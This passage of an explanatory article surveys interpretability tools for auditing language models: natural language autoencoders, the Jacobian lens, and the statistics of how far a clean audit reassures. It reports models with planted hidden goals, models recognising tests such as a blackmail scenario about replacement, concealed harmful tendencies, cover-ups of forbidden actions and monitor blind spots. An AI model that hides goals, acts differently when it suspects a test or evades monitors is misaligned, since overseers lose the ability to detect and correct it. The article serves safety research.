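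However, Lindsey and colleagues had an easier task than an auditor would. They already knew about the goal, and the text they used to train the transcoder included the fake documents. A comparison of dialogues where the model misbehaved with ones where it didn't might have missed the feature, because the feature was active in both.

### Turning activations into text

In an earlier experiment, automated auditors found the hidden goal when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the fake documents, but failed when the autoencoder's training text didn't include them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to avoid this problem. It has no fixed dictionary, so it doesn't need a separate feature for each concept.

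A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the residual stream at one token in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation match the original:

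error = Σ (original entry − rebuilt entry)²

score = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's average error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These formulas don't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

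The descriptions contain some invented claims. When Claude was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Longer training did little to reduce the rate of false claims.

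Those checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about the model's hidden reasoning matter most in an audit, but they are harder to check. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred.

### How many audits succeeded

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with the planted goal. The auditor could question the model and use various tools, and it succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented mistakes in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of audits with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 percent without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a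 typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description that attributed the choice to known biases of reward models.

The researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text without the fake documents, which makes the improvement more impressive. Its two halves started as copies of the model trained on those documents, but a real auditor could do the same.

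At least 85 percent of the audits failed to find a hidden goal that the model certainly had. In those audits, the auditor could still have noticed the chocolate and the strange verses without discovering why they occurred. The success rate measures only how often auditors identified the goal, and they may have noticed that something was wrong much more often.

The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. One for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor with only the later layer's descriptions might have listed many biases without finding what connected them.

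### When a model recognises a test

Researchers also audit a model by putting it in simulated situations and watching what it does. These tests are less informative if the model can recognise a simulation and behaves differently in one. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. It did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning contained no mention of a possible test. But the autoencoder's description of the model's internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

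Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by having another model read the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, Claude recognised the test on 26 percent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It also did so 16 percent of the time in a test of whether it would do damage while coding, such as deleting important files, although it never wrote that it suspected anything. Less than 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai were counted as showing awareness of a test.

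Counting a transcript because of a single description could easily cause false alarms. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, about 40 percent of transcripts would have at least one such mistake among their 50 descriptions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low figure for real conversations suggests that these mistakes are much rarer than one in 100, at least in ordinary text.

Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect this belief:

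- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 kinds of test, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions it was 4 percent, from two conversations that were about designing tests.
- **Steering.** On six tests, the researchers strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected.
- **Realism.** They rewrote 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests. An exam question in chemistry, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences could be chance.

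The steering result is the weakest of the three because the verbaliser reads the same activations that the researchers altered. It shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction, but not that Claude recognises tests when nobody is steering it. The other two results are better evidence, but they can't fully separate Claude's recognition of a test from the verbaliser's. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name, and the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude, might recognise the benchmark from an activation that contained only the details of a coding problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbaliser receives only one activation, not the whole text.

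In the blackmail test, the tool made the opposite mistake, finding awareness in fewer transcripts than Claude had openly written about it in. This was partly because the researchers sampled so few tokens. If a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token answer, 50 random tokens have only about a 22 percent chance of including any of them. But the descriptions also failed to mention the suspicion right next to the places where Claude had written it down. In these transcripts, the tool's failure to report suspicion was not evidence that the model suspected nothing.

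### Words the model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced another way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

To build it, the researchers calculated how a slight change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

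J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ small change at this layer)

Both changes are lists of numbers, so J is a table with one entry for each pairing of a number in the first list with a number in the second. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of the word "fake" by 0.5 on one text, 0.3 on another and 0.1 on a third. The average is 0.3, so the direction generally makes the model more likely to use the word "fake". If the push raised the score on some texts and lowered it on others, the average would be close to zero. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, and the model then converts the result into scores for words, as it does with its real final layer.

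When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted. The J-lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

The researchers compare the representations that the J-lens detects to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and out of awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. A person can then report the information, deliberately keep it in mind, reason with it and use it for different tasks, but the workspace can hold only a little at once. The researchers found all of these properties in the representations. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

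The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they point out several differences from the brain. Global workspace theory involves signals that circulate between brain regions, whereas a language model's layers run once, in order, for each token. The model also has no clearly separate processes for different kinds of input, and it is unclear whether information enters its workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that it seems to in people. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, call the finding exciting and see it as a possible analogue of the brain's workspace. They discuss these parallels and their limits, and propose further tests based on experiments with people. In their view, a conscious machine would need to make information available for flexible use throughout the system and also monitor itself.

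The J-lens also detected traits that had been deliberately trained into models. In a model trained to exploit reward models, it listed "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests of other models, it sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated these representations, some models showed harmful tendencies they had otherwise concealed. This shows that recognising a test can change what a model does, which is the kind of evidence the autoencoder's descriptions lacked.

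If the workspace account is right, an empty reading from the J-lens would be some evidence that the model isn't working out a complicated plan, since such planning should pass through the workspace. It would be much weaker evidence against a simple habit, such as recommending chocolate for soup, which may not need the workspace at all. The J-lens can also miss things within the workspace, because it is limited to single-token concepts and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, fits a separate J to each group of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original probably missed some of them.

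### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and a tool raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the 900 that don't. It will then correctly stay silent on 855 of them. How reassuring its silence is depends on how many of the 100 hidden goals it misses:

| Share of hidden goals the tool catches | Hidden goals missed | Chance of a hidden goal after no alarm | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm |
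|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 ÷ 865 = 1% | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% |
| 30% | 70 | 70 ÷ 925 = 8% | 30 ÷ 75 = 40% |
| 15% | 85 | 85 ÷ 940 = 9% | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |

Before the audit, the chance of a problem was 10 percent. If the best tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent, but it hardly changes if either of the other tools finds nothing. A positive result from even the worst tool raises the chance to 25 percent, so a tool can be well worth using even if a negative result from it gives little reason to trust a model.

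The last row uses the top success rate from the audits of the planted goal, but it shouldn't be read as the result for natural language autoencoders. The 10 and 5 percent are invented, and a success rate on one model with a hidden goal can't show how often auditors would report such a goal in a model without one. A goal that arose by accident might also be easier or harder to find than one that researchers planted.

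### Why more prompts may not help

An auditor might try to make up for a weak tool by running it on more prompts. Suppose a feature for deception is active on none of 300 randomly chosen prompts. By the same calculation as for sentence templates, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the feature's true rate of activation is below 1 percent. For larger samples, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts.

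The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. If the 300 were ordinary questions from the public, the limit would not cover prompts that give the model access to a company's servers and a reason to hide something. Even for ordinary questions, the rate could be just under 1 percent, or almost 10,000 cases in a million conversations.

The calculation also assumes that the feature is active whenever the model represents deception. If it is active in only some of those cases, then

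upper limit on the true rate = upper limit on the observed rate ÷ share of cases the tool detects

If a tool detects 30 percent of cases and finds nothing on 300 prompts, the upper limit on how often the model represents deception is about 3.3 percent of prompts. If the tool detects only 5 percent of cases, the limit is 20 percent. If the dictionary has no feature for deception, the tool detects no cases and the result sets no limit. The model could represent deception on every prompt, and finding nothing on 30,000 prompts would be no more reassuring than finding nothing on 300.

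The same problem affects repeated audits. If each audit has an independent 15 percent chance of finding the hidden goal, ten audits together have about an 80 percent chance of finding it. That calculation doesn't apply if every auditor relies on descriptions from a layer where the goal doesn't show up, because all ten audits may then fail for the same reason.

### Relying on several imperfect tools

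In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare the results with, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent. He doesn't think behavioural tests solve the problem either, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get round them. He would combine interpretability with other checks, such as situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions, so that one check may catch what another misses.

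An audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety if it uses several tools that fail in different ways. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and an auditor tests it with five tools that each catch 30 percent of hidden goals and raise false alarms on 5 percent of safe models. If the tools' errors are independent and none raises an alarm, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 2 percent. However, at least one tool would raise a false alarm on 23 percent of safe models, and auditors would need time to investigate. If all five tools miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms, they provide no more evidence than one tool, and the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

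Natural language autoencoders, the J-lens and questioning the model probably share a weakness, because all three depend on what the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means. Adding a probe or a sparse autoencoder would therefore help more than adding another tool that produces words. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he considers boring but effective.

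Anthropic's interpretability team had more immediate reasons for no longer making full explanation its main aim. Monitoring a model by reading its answers and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also already misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

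Finding nothing is much less of a problem in an investigation than in an audit, because the researchers already know that something went wrong. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. If the descriptions had contained nothing useful, the researchers would still have known there was a fault to look for.

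Monitoring raises the same problem, because a monitor raises no alerts nearly all the time and its users have to decide what that means. Natural language autoencoders also take too much compute for constant monitoring, since they generate hundreds of tokens about every activation they read. A probe takes little enough compute to run constantly, but someone has to choose in advance what it should detect. Researchers can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting many kinds of misbehaviour and counting how many it catches, though the result will apply only to the kinds they planted.
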